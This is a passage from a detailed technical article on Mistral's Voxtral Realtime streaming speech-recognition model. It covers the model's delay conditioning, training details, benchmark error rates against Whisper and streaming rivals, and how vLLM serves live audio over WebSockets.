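| Long English recordings | 10.98% | 7.93% | 7.73% |
| Short English clips | 9.10% | 8.53% | 8.47% |
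| Common Voice | 16.03% | 15.12% | 15.24% |
| FLEURS | 9.06% | 8.87% | 8.72% |

Common Voice is a multilingual collection of short recordings by volunteers. With 32 frames (2.56 seconds) of silence, the error rate on long English recordings fell by 3.25 percentage points, or 30%. The first 16 frames brought nearly all of this gain. The silence doesn't delay the text, because the software can process it before the speaker starts. According to acceldium, the prefix for a stream at the 480 ms setting consists of a start token and 38 [P] tokens, 32 for the silence and 6 for the target delay.

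Liu and colleagues suspect that the silent frames act as attention sinks. In each layer, the attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier position is useful for the current prediction. Language models often put the surplus weight on the first few tokens, whatever these contain. With silent frames at the start, the surplus would fall harmlessly on them instead of on the first moments of real speech. Liu and colleagues leave this hypothesis to later research, but the results give it some support. Long recordings gained far more from the silence than short clips did. If the silence only helped with the opening words, short clips should have gained the most, since those words make up a larger share of them.

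The test doesn't show what happens in longer streams. Two of the four sets of long recordings are company earnings calls that Liu and colleagues cut into ten-minute pieces. Each piece takes 7,500 frames, so the silent frames at the start stay inside the 8,192-position window until the end. In a live meeting, they would leave the window after about 11 minutes. If they do serve as attention sinks, accuracy could fall after that.

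## How one model was trained for every delay from 80 ms to 2.4 seconds

Voxtral Realtime uses the same weights at every delay setting, so developers can choose the target delay when they run the model. Mistral made this possible by varying the delay during training. For each recording, the training software picked a target delay at random from 80 ms to 2,400 ms in steps of 80 ms, with all 30 values equally likely, and shifted the target text by that amount.

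In the earlier example, "Take" ends in frame 3. Its word-boundary token, [W], belongs in frame 4 if the target delay is 80 ms, in frame 9 if it is 480 ms and in frame 33 if it is 2,400 ms. Because the right output for the same sound depends on the delay, the decoder needs the delay as an extra input. Without it, the model would have no information about when to write the first word, though it could later infer the delay from how far its own text trailed the sound.

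Only a fifth of the delays sampled in training are 480 ms or less, and half are above 1,200 ms, where the model card offers users just one setting, 2,400 ms. Liu and colleagues don't compare this uniform sampling with sampling that favours short delays, but the short settings seem to have room for improvement. In *Look Less, Hear Better*, ordinary retraining with the same 30 delays cut the English error rate at 80 ms from 12.7% to 10.9%, while the rate at 960 ms barely changed. Reinforcement learning then cut the 80 ms rate to 8.8%, even though this stage used only the 480 ms setting. Training at one delay can evidently improve accuracy at another. Part of the gain may come from familiar material, since GigaSpeech, LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli supplied both retraining data and test sets, but familiarity alone would probably have lowered the 960 ms rate too.

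### How the decoder receives the delay

Mistral's method is called Ada RMS-Norm, short for adaptive root-mean-square normalisation. Like the encoder's layers, each of the decoder's 26 layers, or blocks, has an attention step and a feed-forward step. A block turns its input x into its output y in two steps:

h = x + Attn(RMSNorm(x))

y = h + FFN(RMSNorm(h) ⊙ (1 + g(τ)))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
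| x, h, y | The block's input, the result after attention and the block's output, each with 3,072 numbers per position |
| Attn | Attention |
| FFN | The feed-forward network |
| RMSNorm | Divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight |
| τ | The target delay in frames (6 for 480 ms) |
| g(τ) | A list of 3,072 numbers computed from the delay |
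| ⊙ | Multiplication entry by entry |

The delay rescales the input of every feed-forward network. If an entry of g(τ) is 0.2, the corresponding number in the input grows by 20%. An entry of −0.5 halves the number, and an entry of 0 leaves it unchanged. The model can therefore strengthen some features at short delays and others at long ones. The attention step has no such factor, so the delay affects it only indirectly, through the output of earlier blocks. Liu and colleagues call the conditioning "additive", but in their equation it is multiplicative.

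To compute g(τ), the software first turns the delay into a list of cosines and sines at different frequencies, as vLLM's code for the model shows. A small network then squeezes this list down to 32 numbers and expands it again:

g(τ) = B · GELU(A · s(τ))

s(τ) is the list of 3,072 cosines and sines, and A and B are learned matrices. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. According to acceldium, every block has its own A and B, which makes 26 × 2 × 3,072 × 32, or about 5.1 million parameters. This agrees with the 5 million in Mistral's paper and is roughly 0.1% of the model's 4.4 billion. A full 3,072 × 3,072 matrix in each block would have required 245 million parameters.

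The method adds very little computation, because g(τ) depends on the delay and not on the sound. Software can compute it once and reuse it for the whole stream. acceldium's version does this when it converts the model, but it stores the factors for a delay of 480 ms, so the converted file is fixed at that delay.

### Other ways to set the delay

Delayed Streams Modeling, the Kyutai method that Mistral adapted, adds the delay to the decoder's input:

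input_t = audio_t + embedding(token_{t−1}) + s(τ)

This is simple, but the delay enters only once, before the first block, and shares 3,072 numbers with the sound and the text. A special token in the text stream could instead give the decoder the delay through attention, but it would leave the attention window after about 11 minutes, so the software would have to keep repeating it. Ada RMS-Norm avoids both problems by supplying the delay in every block at every step.

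Liu and colleagues compared the three methods by tracking the word error rate on three FLEURS languages during training. The summed embedding and the special tokens performed about equally well. With Ada RMS-Norm, the model learned faster and ended with fewer errors. The result supports Mistral's choice, but three languages are a small sample, and the paper plots the results as curves without a table of values. The comparison also doesn't show whether the advantage comes from supplying the delay in every block or from multiplying instead of adding.

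The method also works outside Mistral's network. Takagi and colleagues used Ada RMS-Norm with a different encoder and language model, and sampled only five delays, from 160 to 800 ms. They did not test the other two ways of supplying the delay. Their factorised model became more accurate up to 480 ms and changed little after that. But in their version of the original Kyutai design, the Japanese error rate rose at 800 ms, even though a longer delay gives the decoder more sound to work with. A model trained on several delays therefore isn't always more accurate at the longer ones.

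Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed delay setting in *X2Streaming-ASR*. Their Chinese and English model builds on Voxtral Realtime, but every 80 ms it chooses whether to wait for more sound or write text. It can write several tokens before it takes in the next piece of sound. Reinforcement learning rewards it for text that is correct and early. On AISHELL-1, a Mandarin test set, it had a character error rate of 1.53%, and characters appeared on average 32 ms after the speaker finished them, according to an alignment program. With a fixed delay, the same model needed a setting of 640 ms, with an average wait of 401 ms, to reach 1.58%.

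This test favours the flexible version, because the model had been trained to choose its own timing. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that a fixed schedule causes substantial unnecessary waiting. There is still a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. A variant with a different reward reached 1.09%, but waited 346 ms on average. Voxtral Realtime's fixed setting has the advantage that a developer can choose the balance between speed and accuracy without training anything.

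### From Ministral 3B to a speech model

The decoder began as Ministral 3B. The paper *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made it from Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters. Mistral removed the parts that contributed least and trained the smaller network to imitate the original's predictions, repeating this to produce models of 14, 8 and finally 3 billion parameters. Ministral 3B has three versions (a base model, one for following instructions and one for reasoning), and Liu and colleagues don't specify which one they used.

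Ministral 3B brought knowledge of words, spelling and grammar, but it had never processed sound. The encoder and adapter, on the other hand, started with random weights, so their first outputs were noise. If Mistral had trained all three parts together from the beginning, the decoder would have adjusted to this noise and could have lost some of what it knew. Mistral therefore trained the model in two phases:

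| | Encoder warm-up | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 5% | 95% |
| Parts that change | Encoder and adapter | All three |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.00006 |

During the warm-up, the decoder still predicts tokens, and training uses its errors to adjust the encoder and adapter while keeping the decoder's own weights fixed. Joint training uses a learning rate almost seven times lower, so each update changes the weights less, which also helps protect the decoder. The paper gives no results for a model trained without the warm-up, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

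Mistral used a batch of 370 hours of audio for each update, which is about 16.7 million token predictions at 12.5 frames a second. Each of the 30 delays gets about 12 hours of that audio on average, so no single delay dominates an update.

### Why the model began to ignore the sound

During training, Mistral ran into a problem that starts with the way the decoder stores its vocabulary. A single table holds an embedding for each of 131,072 tokens, and the decoder uses it twice. On the input side, it looks up the embedding of the last token. On the output side, it compares every embedding with its final vector, d, to get the token's score:

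z_v = embedding(v) · d

*Ministral 3* explains that the 3B model uses the same table for input and output to save parameters. The table has about 403 million parameters, and a second one would add the same number.

As training went on, the scores kept growing. Because of the shared table, the text embeddings grew with them, while the audio vectors shrank. The decoder adds the two together, so audio made up less and less of its input. Suppose an audio vector and a text embedding both have length 1 and are at right angles. The audio vector is then 71% as long as their sum. If the text embedding grows to length 10, this falls to 10%. RMSNorm can't restore the balance, because it rescales the sum as a whole. Liu and colleagues found that the model relied increasingly on the text it had already written and ignored the audio.

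Ordinary training doesn't prevent this growth, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Mistral's remedy was the z-loss, an extra penalty that does respond to the overall level of the scores. In its usual form, the training loss becomes

L = −log P(v*) + λ (log Z)², where Z = Σ_u exp(z_u)

The first term is the ordinary loss for the correct token, v*. Z is the sum that turns scores into probabilities, and λ is a small constant whose value the paper doesn't give. The penalty is zero when log Z is 0, that is, when Z is 1. With a vocabulary of just two tokens, it works like this:

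| Scores | Probabilities | log Z | (log Z)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% and 12% | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 102 and 100 | 88% and 12% | 102.1 | 10,430 |

The ordinary loss is the same in both rows, but the penalty is over 2,000 times larger in the second. With the z-loss, the lengths of the audio and text embeddings stabilized. The paper doesn't report how much the penalty changed the error rate.

Separate input and output embedding tables, which the 8B and 14B Ministral models have, might also have helped, since growth in the output embeddings would no longer directly lengthen the input embeddings. They would have made Voxtral Realtime about 9% larger. Takagi and colleagues trained their factorised model without a z-loss, but this is weak evidence that Mistral could have done the same, because they froze the original language model's weights and trained small additional matrices, so its existing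 embeddings couldn't grow.

### What Mistral has not disclosed

Mistral describes the training data for Voxtral Realtime only as a "large-scale dataset spanning 13 languages". In its paper, Mistral doesn't give the number of hours, the sources or the share of each language. It also doesn't say whether people or software wrote the transcripts, or where the word timestamps came from. The total hours can't be calculated from the batch size, because Mistral hasn't published the number of updates and may have used recordings more than once. For scale, the 680,000 hours that OpenAI reported for the original Whisper would fill about 1,840 of Mistral's batches.

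Other researchers have been more open about their data. *Look Less, Hear Better* names all 12 public collections used to retrain Voxtral Realtime, about 175,000 hours of English audio in total. Anyone with enough computing power could assemble much the same data. Developers can download and retrain Voxtral Realtime, as those researchers did, but they can't repeat Mistral's original training.

The missing information also makes the model's results harder to interpret. If Voxtral Realtime beats another streaming model, the reason could be its design or more and better training data. A high error rate in one language could come from a lack of training recordings in that language. Outsiders also can't check whether the training set included any test recordings, a real possibility with public collections such as FLEURS and Common Voice. These doubts apply less to Mistral's comparison of the three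 ways to supply the delay, because all the versions presumably used the same training data.

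## How accuracy changes with the delay

Voxtral Realtime makes fewer errors when it waits longer, but most of the benefit comes early. On FLEURS, raising the target delay from 240 to 480 ms cut the average error rate by 2.1 percentage points. Going from 960 to 2,400 ms, a step six times as long, cut it by only 1.0. In *Voxtral Realtime*, Liu and colleagues report four delay settings on four groups of tests:

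| Group | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Short English | Ten sets: audiobooks (LibriSpeech clean and the harder LibriSpeech other), audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos (GigaSpeech), European Parliament speeches (VoxPopuli), telephone conversations (Switchboard and CallHome), sentences read in noisy places (CHiME-4), financial meetings (SPGISpeech), TED talks (TED-LIUM) and earnings calls (Earnings-22) |
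| Long English | Four sets: excerpts from a late-night television show (Meanwhile), full-length TED talks, and ten-minute pieces of earnings calls (Earnings-21 and Earnings-22) |
| FLEURS | Wikipedia sentences read aloud in all 13 languages |
| Common Voice | Short recordings by volunteers; the average leaves out Arabic, where every model's error rate was above 45% |

The next table gives the average error rates in percent. "DSM" refers to Kyutai's own speech recognition models, and Nemotron Streaming is a small open model from Nvidia. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe are commercial services.

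| Model | Delay | Short English | Long English | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime | 240 ms | 9.95 | 9.29 | 10.80 | 19.22 |
| Voxtral Realtime | 480 ms | 8.47 | 7.73 | 8.72 | 15.24 |
| Voxtral Realtime | 960 ms | 7.94 | 7.13 | 7.70 | 11.99 |
| Voxtral Realtime | 2,400 ms | 7.72 | 6.93 | 6.73 | 10.47 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | Batch | 7.27 | 7.11 | 5.90 | 8.07 |
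| Whisper | Batch | 8.39 | 7.97 | 8.23 | 14.25 |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | Not given | 7.33 | 7.43 | 8.34 | 20.85 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | Not given | 7.93 | 7.97 | 7.95 | 12.85 |
| DSM 1B | 500 ms | 12.26 | 13.83 | – | – |
| DSM 2.6B | 2,500 ms | 8.11 | 7.72 | – | – |
| Nemotron Streaming | 560 ms | 9.59 | 14.29 | – | – |
| Nemotron Streaming | 1,120 ms | 9.41 | 13.02 | – | – |

Mistral AI's model card adds a FLEURS average of 12.60% at 160 ms. Dividing each improvement by the extra delay shows how quickly the returns shrink:

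| Change in delay | Improvement on FLEURS | Improvement per extra 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 160 to 240 ms | 1.80 points | 2.25 points |
| 240 to 480 ms | 2.08 points | 0.87 points |
| 480 to 960 ms | 1.02 points | 0.21 points |
| 960 to 2,400 ms | 0.97 points | 0.07 points |

Above 480 ms, each extra 100 ms of delay improves accuracy only a quarter as much as it does just below 480 ms, which supports Mistral's recommendation of 480 ms as a general setting. In English there is little reason to go beyond 960 ms, because increasing the delay from there to 2,400 ms improved both English averages by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.0 on FLEURS and 1.5 on Common Voice.

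Among the English recordings, noisy ones gain the most from a longer delay. When the delay rose from 240 to 2,400 ms, the error rate fell from 18.07% to 12.18% on CHiME-4, which has noisy recordings, but only from 14.66% to 13.44% on CallHome, which has telephone conversations. If a passing bus drowns out a word, the next few words can help the model work out what it was. Most of the errors on CallHome must have causes other than missing context, since even the batch model, which has the whole recording, has an error rate of 12.74%.

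Error rates on single test sets also fluctuate. On SPGISpeech, the error rate was 1.96% at 480 ms and 2.36% at 960 ms, so a difference of a few tenths of a point on one set is weak evidence that one delay is more accurate than another.

### Differences between languages

The table shows the FLEURS error rates in percent for each language. It combines the paper's results with the 160 ms row from the model card and starts with the languages whose error rates fell most between delays of 240 and 2,400 ms. The figures for Chinese and Japanese are character error rates.

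| Language | 160 ms | 240 ms | 480 ms | 960 ms | 2,400 ms | Batch model | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 19.17 | 15.17 | 9.59 | 6.80 | 5.50 | 4.14 | 4.97 |
| Arabic | 24.33 | 23.95 | 22.53 | 20.32 | 14.71 | 13.54 | 15.44 |
| Chinese | 17.67 | 13.84 | 10.45 | 8.99 | 8.48 | 7.30 | 7.94 |
| German | 9.50 | 8.15 | 6.19 | 4.87 | 4.15 | 3.54 | 5.46 |
| Portuguese | 10.01 | 7.51 | 5.03 | 4.57 | 3.93 | 3.56 | 3.90 |
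| Hindi | 15.28 | 14.26 | 12.88 | 11.82 | 10.73 | 10.33 | 28.87 |
| Dutch | 11.39 | 9.23 | 7.07 | 6.76 | 5.91 | 4.78 | 5.87 |
| Korean | 19.81 | 17.56 | 15.74 | 14.90 | 14.30 | 12.29 | 14.30 |
| French | 9.75 | 8.00 | 6.42 | 5.68 | 5.23 | 4.32 | 5.55 |
| Russian | 9.53 | 7.87 | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.41 | 4.75 | 5.13 |
| Italian | 5.59 | 4.41 | 3.27 | 2.46 | 2.37 | 2.17 | 2.71 |
| Spanish | 5.34 | 4.59 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 2.71 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
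| English | 6.46 | 5.91 | 4.90 | 4.34 | 4.05 | 3.32 | 4.00 |

At a delay of 480 ms, the error rate ranges from 3.27% in Italian to 22.53% in Arabic. Much of this spread is unrelated to streaming, because the batch model's error rate also ranges from 2.17% in Italian to 13.54% in Arabic.

Japanese benefits most from a longer delay. Its error rate falls by 64%, from 15.17% to 5.50%, as the delay increases from 240 to 2,400 ms. Liu and colleagues don't explain why, but the writing system is a likely reason. Many Japanese words sound alike but have different characters. *Hashi*, for example, can mean "bridge" or "chopsticks", and the verb that shows which is meant ("cross" or "eat with") comes afterwards. With a delay of only 240 ms, the model must often choose the characters before it hears the verb.

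Arabic is unusual in improving more at the longer delays. Its error rate falls by 3.6 points between 240 and 960 ms and by another 5.6 points by 2,400 ms. On Common Voice, however, it stays at about 50% whatever the delay. Chinese gains even more on Common Voice than on FLEURS, with its error rate falling from 43.93% at 240 ms to 17.00% at 2,400 ms. That is still well above the batch model's 9.04% on the same recordings.

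Mistral reports as its main result that Voxtral Realtime performs on a par with Whisper at a delay of 480 ms. The average error rates on FLEURS are close (8.72% for Voxtral Realtime and 8.23% for Whisper), but Whisper is more accurate in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception is Hindi, which raises Whisper's average considerably. Without Hindi, Voxtral Realtime averages 8.4% and Whisper 6.5%. Voxtral Realtime draws level on the other 12 languages only at 2,400 ms, where it averages 6.4%.

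Handy, an open-source dictation app, got a similar result when it tested a compressed copy of Voxtral Realtime in the same 13 languages. Whisper large v3 was more accurate in 12 of them. Voxtral Realtime was furthest behind the best model in Japanese, with 4.1 times its error rate, and in English, with 3.6 times.

The claim of parity is better supported for English. At a delay of 480 ms, Voxtral Realtime beats Whisper on five of the ten short English sets and has a slightly lower average word error rate on long recordings. It is much weaker on noisy speech, with a word error rate of 15.00% on CHiME-4, against 10.88% for Whisper.

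### Mistral's launch claims

Mistral AI's launch post advertises latency "configurable down to sub-200ms". It says that the model "stays within 1-2% word error rate" at a delay of 480 ms and "matches" Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 at 2.4 seconds.

Only the 80 ms and 160 ms settings are below 200 ms, and the paper gives no error rates for either. The model card lists an error rate of 12.60% at 160 ms, more than twice the batch model's 5.90%. The launch post suggests "sub-200ms" transcription for voice agents, but the "near-offline accuracy" it promises for the same use refers to a delay of 480 ms, so developers can't have both at once.

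The model card has no error rate for 80 ms, but *Look Less, Hear Better* does, in a test on eight English sets:

| Target delay | Word error rate | Median measured delay | Slowest 5% of clips averaged at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 12.67% | 0.77 s | 1.32 s |
| 240 ms | 9.57% | 0.93 s | 1.23 s |
| 480 ms | 8.31% | 1.17 s | 1.41 s |
| 960 ms | 7.77% | 1.65 s | 1.87 s |

The 80 ms setting is a poor choice because the 240 ms setting makes a quarter fewer errors and adds only 0.16 seconds to the median delay. The 240 ms setting also has a shorter average delay in the slowest clips.

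The other two claims depend on the gap between Voxtral Realtime and the batch model, which varies greatly between groups of tests. A negative gap means Voxtral Realtime is more accurate.

| Tests | Gap at 480 ms | Gap at 2,400 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Short English | 1.20 points | 0.45 points |
| Long English | 0.62 points | −0.18 points |
| FLEURS | 2.82 points | 0.83 points |
| Common Voice | 7.17 points | 2.40 points |

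The "within 1-2%" claim holds for English but not for the 13 languages together. On FLEURS, which the launch post uses for its chart, the gap across the 13 languages with a 480 ms delay is 2.8 points, or 48% more errors. The gap is below two points only in English, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

Mistral may have based the claim on fewer languages. Elsewhere in the post, it gives the batch model an error rate of about 4% on the "top-10 languages" of FLEURS. Without Arabic, Hindi and Korean, the batch model's three weakest languages, its average is 4.05%. On the remaining ten, Voxtral Realtime is 2.2 points behind at 480 ms, slightly more than Mistral claimed.

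At a delay of 2.4 seconds, "matches" is a fair description for long English recordings, where Voxtral Realtime ties with the batch model on one set and is slightly better on the other three. It is too generous for FLEURS, where Voxtral Realtime is less accurate in every language, with gaps from 0.08 points in Spanish to 2.01 in Korean. Liu and colleagues describe the result more carefully in their paper, as accuracy "within 1%" of the batch model. But they also write that at settings such as 960 ms, Voxtral Realtime matches or surpasses strong batch models, including Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, on several English and multilingual benchmarks. At that delay, it equals or beats Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 on only three sets, all English.

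### Two sets of English scores

Mistral has published different results for Voxtral Realtime at 480 ms. The FLEURS figures in the paper and the Mistral AI model card are identical, but the English ones often differ:

| Test set | Paper | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| CHiME-4 | 15.00% | 12.41% |
| GigaSpeech | 11.05% | 10.50% |
| VoxPopuli | 7.87% | 7.35% |
| Switchboard | 11.90% | 11.65% |
| SPGISpeech | 1.96% | 1.73% |
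| Earnings-21, long | 10.46% | 10.23% |
| Earnings-22, long | 12.46% | 12.30% |
| TED-LIUM, long | 2.94% | 3.17% |
| Meanwhile | 5.05% | 5.05% |

Some column headings in the model card are wrong. For example, the first column for short English is labelled "CHiME-4" but contains the GigaSpeech results. Readers can identify the columns from the batch model's scores, which are the same in both documents apart from rounding.

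If Mistral had changed the recordings or the rules for counting errors, the batch model's scores would probably have changed too, so the difference seems to come from how Mistral ran Voxtral Realtime or from which version of the model it tested. The silence that Mistral adds before a recording affects accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain the difference. The FLEURS average of 8.72% in both documents is the result with 32 silent frames, and fewer frames gave a higher error rate. Mistral doesn't mention the discrepancy, so the exact reason is unknown.

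If the table used the model card's figures for the five short sets, Voxtral Realtime's average over all ten sets would fall from 8.47% to 8.05%, putting it slightly ahead of Whisper (8.39%) instead of slightly behind.

### Streaming rivals and the Open ASR Leaderboard

Scribe v2 Realtime is the strongest competitor among the commercial services in the paper. At 480 ms, Voxtral Realtime is less accurate than Scribe on every test group except Common Voice. At 960 ms, it is more accurate on three of the four groups, but Scribe is still more accurate on short English, even when Voxtral's delay is raised to 2,400 ms. Scribe seems to have trouble with the type of recording in Common Voice, where its error rate averages 20.85%. Its German error rate is 16.60% there, compared with 4.31% on FLEURS.

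Liu and colleagues write that Voxtral Realtime "substantially outperforms" open streaming models at comparable latencies in every group of tests. The evidence is strongest for long recordings. On ten-minute pieces of Earnings-22, Nemotron Streaming has a word error rate of 23.53% at 560 ms, and Voxtral Realtime has 12.46% at 480 ms. On short clips from the same collection, Nemotron has 12.48% and Voxtral 11.71%, so Nemotron's errors on the long pieces evidently increase because of their length, not their subject.

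The claim is wrong for English Common Voice recordings. Nemotron's error rate is 12.33% at a delay of 560 ms, compared with 15.18% for Voxtral Realtime at 480 ms, and Nemotron's is also lower at about one second.

On short English clips, Voxtral Realtime's lead over Kyutai's larger model, DSM 2.6B, depends on a single test set. At a delay of about 2.4 seconds, Voxtral Realtime averages 7.72% and DSM 2.6B averages 8.11%. Without CHiME-4, where DSM 2.6B does badly, DSM 2.6B is slightly ahead, at 7.15% against 7.22%. Voxtral Realtime's lead on long recordings is more solid because it is ahead on all four sets, averaging 6.93% against 7.72%. It also covers 13 languages, while DSM 2.6B covers only English.

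Mistral appears to have tested Nemotron fairly, at least on short clips. Banfic, Fan and colleagues measured the same model at the same delay for Microsoft in *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026). On the seven English test sets both teams used, Nemotron's average word error rate was 6.63% in Microsoft's test and 6.59% in Mistral's.

The results are less favourable in a public ranking of speech recognition models. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ranking's maintainers run the evaluation scripts that developers submit, so that every model is scored under the same rules. The English ranking uses eight sets of clips, mostly under 30 seconds long. Mistral's paper also uses seven of these sets, and the eighth is AMI, a collection of recorded meetings.

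Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Mistral AI's streaming model in 40th place out of 52 on this leaderboard, with an error rate of 7.7%. Codesota hasn't verified the entry, but the scores on individual datasets are close to those in the paper at a delay of 480 ms. Most models on the leaderboard do batch transcription, so the rank makes the streaming model look worse than it is. In March 2026, the best model had an error rate of 5.42% and Whisper large v3 had 7.44%.

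But two streaming models that are less accurate than Voxtral Realtime in Mistral's paper are more accurate on this leaderboard. *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026) gives leaderboard averages of 7.16% for Nemotron at 1.12 seconds and 6.40% for Kyutai's 2.6B model at 2.5 seconds. Both delays are longer than the 480 ms used for Voxtral Realtime, which accounts for some of their advantage.

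AMI accounts for much of the rest. Voxtral Realtime has an error rate of 17.1% on its meeting recordings, compared with 11.6% for Nemotron and 12.2% for Kyutai's model. Without AMI, Voxtral Realtime would average about 6.4% and Nemotron 6.5%, though Kyutai's model would still have the lowest rate at 5.6%. Mistral's paper leaves out AMI and includes CHiME-4, on which both rivals do poorly. The ranking of these models on short English clips therefore depends heavily on whether the test includes meetings or background noise.

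### Tests by other researchers

Two teams developing competing models tested Voxtral Realtime at opposite ends of its delay range. In *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026), Tu, Peng and colleagues from Microsoft Research and elsewhere used the longest delay, 2,400 ms. They measured word error rates of 1.88% on LibriSpeech clean, 4.10% on LibriSpeech other and 10.11% on GigaSpeech, close to Mistral's own figures of 1.82%, 4.03% and 10.60%. On both LibriSpeech sets, Voxtral Realtime was the most accurate of the streaming models they compared, ahead of their own.

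*Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, used the 160 ms setting. The table gives average error rates over the paper's eight English and five Chinese test sets. Confucius4-R2T2 is the company's own model, shown here in its more accurate mode, and X-ASR is another open model for Chinese and English.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
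| Confucius4-R2T2 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| X-ASR | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| Voxtral Realtime | 10.7% | 33.2% |

These settings aren't fully comparable. For the other three models, 160 ms is the length of each piece of audio they take in. Confucius4-R2T2 can also delay an uncertain word for as long as necessary, while Voxtral Realtime follows a fixed schedule. The English figures therefore don't show how the models would compare if users waited equally long for each word.

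That can hardly explain the result in Chinese, where Nemotron 3.5 was also far ahead. On recordings of Chinese meetings, Voxtral Realtime had a character error rate of 66.5%, which makes the transcript useless. Mistral's results also show high error rates in Chinese at short delays, but a longer delay solves only part of the problem. Tu and colleagues measured an error rate of 9.56% for Voxtral Realtime at 2,400 ms on the Mandarin test set AISHELL-1, while X-ASR got 3.61% with 1.92-second chunks.

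Voxtral Realtime's errors in Chinese probably have more to do with a shortage of Chinese in Mistral's undisclosed training data than with the architecture. Lin and colleagues' Chinese and English model, which builds on Voxtral Realtime, had an error rate of about 1.6% on AISHELL-1 with a fixed delay of 640 ms.

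## Serving live audio, and the latency users see

A language model server normally receives a complete prompt before it computes anything, then returns the answer token by token. Live transcription needs a server that accepts input while it produces output. Voxtral Realtime receives new audio every 80 ms while it is still writing the text for earlier audio, and each token it writes becomes part of its next input.

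The serving program vLLM could already output tokens one at a time, but it needed the full input at the start. vLLM's developers explain that splitting the audio into short, separate requests doesn't solve this, because the server must finish each piece before responding to it. It therefore alternates between receiving audio and producing text instead of doing both at once. With Meta and Mistral, the developers added three things to vLLM: a memory system for two parts that run at different speeds, requests that stay open, and a connection that carries sound and text at the same time.

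### One pool of memory for two speeds

A stream's KV cache grows with every step, and how long someone will talk isn't known in advance. vLLM therefore uses paged attention, which divides the cache memory into small blocks, typically with room for 16 positions each, and gives a stream another block whenever its last one is full. To find position 100, the software divides 100 by 16 and reads place 4 in the stream's block 6 (counting both from 0).

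Voxtral Realtime has two caches, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. The encoder produces 50 vectors a second and the decoder takes 12.5 steps a second, so every 80 ms the encoder's cache grows by four positions and the decoder's by one. Standard paged attention assumes that both caches grow by one position per step. When the decoder is at position 100, the encoder has reached positions 400 to 403. With 16 positions per block, the encoder's positions would be in block 25, while the decoder's would be in block 6.

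The solution in *Voxtral Realtime* is to make the encoder's blocks four times as long. This is how the caches look after ten seconds of audio:

| | Decoder | Encoder, standard blocks | Encoder, stretched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 125 | 500 | 500 |
| Positions per block | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Audio per block | 1.28 s | 0.32 s | 1.28 s |
| Blocks in use | 8 | 32 | 8 |

Encoder positions 400 to 403 now fall in block 6 too, at places 16 to 19. The factor must be four so that matching blocks in the two caches cover the same stretch of audio. The software also multiplies the recorded sequence lengths by four and turns each place in a decoder block into four consecutive places in an encoder block. Both caches can then share one memory pool.

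### Requests that stay open

The second addition is the resumable request. When a stream starts, vLLM creates an "anchor" request with the first stretch of audio, which keeps its cache until the session ends. Each update adds the next 80 ms of audio and the decoder's last token. The decoder then takes one step and returns one new token. Updates that arrive while the model is busy wait in a queue.

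The cache holds no keys or values for the newest token, because the model has generated it but not yet processed it as input. vLLM therefore drops this token from the stored sequence. This loses no information in Voxtral Realtime, because the software still adds the token's embedding to the next audio vector.

Separate requests could also reuse earlier results through prefix caching, but less efficiently. vLLM might delete the stored blocks between two pieces of audio to make room for other users. Prefix caching also works only with full blocks, so the server would have to recompute the positions in a partly filled block. With 16 positions per block, it would recompute an average of 7.5 old positions for each new one.

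An open session occupies memory even when no sound arrives, and at launch vLLM did not move idle sessions out of that memory. After 15 seconds of speech, the encoder's cache alone takes up about 200 megabytes, so a hundred participants who mute their microphones without closing their sessions would tie up about 20 gigabytes.

In Mistral's deployment, the decoder runs each step while the server collects the next 80 ms of audio, so a step must take less than 80 ms on average. If it took 100 ms, the 750 steps for a minute of speech would take 75 seconds, and the text for the end of that minute would arrive 15 seconds late. The delay would keep growing until the speaker stopped.

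### The WebSocket connection

On the web, a client usually sends a request and waits for the response. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open and lets both sides send messages at any time. vLLM's code documentation describes the messages for live transcription, and the example client in the launch post shows them in use:

| Sender | Message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `session.created` | Confirms the connection |
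| Client | `session.update` | Names the model |
| Client | `input_audio_buffer.commit` | Starts the stream |
| Client | `input_audio_buffer.append` | Carries a piece of audio; repeats |
| Server | `transcription.delta` | Carries new text; repeats |
| Client | `input_audio_buffer.commit` with `final` set to true | Marks the end of the audio |
| Server | `transcription.done` | Gives the full text and usage figures |

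The same post also lists message names that don't match its own example, such as `response.text.delta`, so developers should follow the code documentation.

The audio is single-channel, with 16-bit samples at 16 kHz. Eighty milliseconds of audio takes up 2,560 bytes, or about 3,400 characters after the client encodes it as text for sending. The client therefore sends roughly 0.34 megabits a second, which an ordinary mobile connection can handle.

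With a live microphone, larger messages add more delay. The example client sends 4,096 bytes at a time, which is 128 ms of sound. This doesn't matter in the example because it reads from a file, but a program that used the same size with a live microphone would hold the first sound in each message for 128 ms before sending it. Messages of 80 ms or less shorten this wait. The example also sends the whole file before it reads any text, so it isn't suitable for measuring latency.

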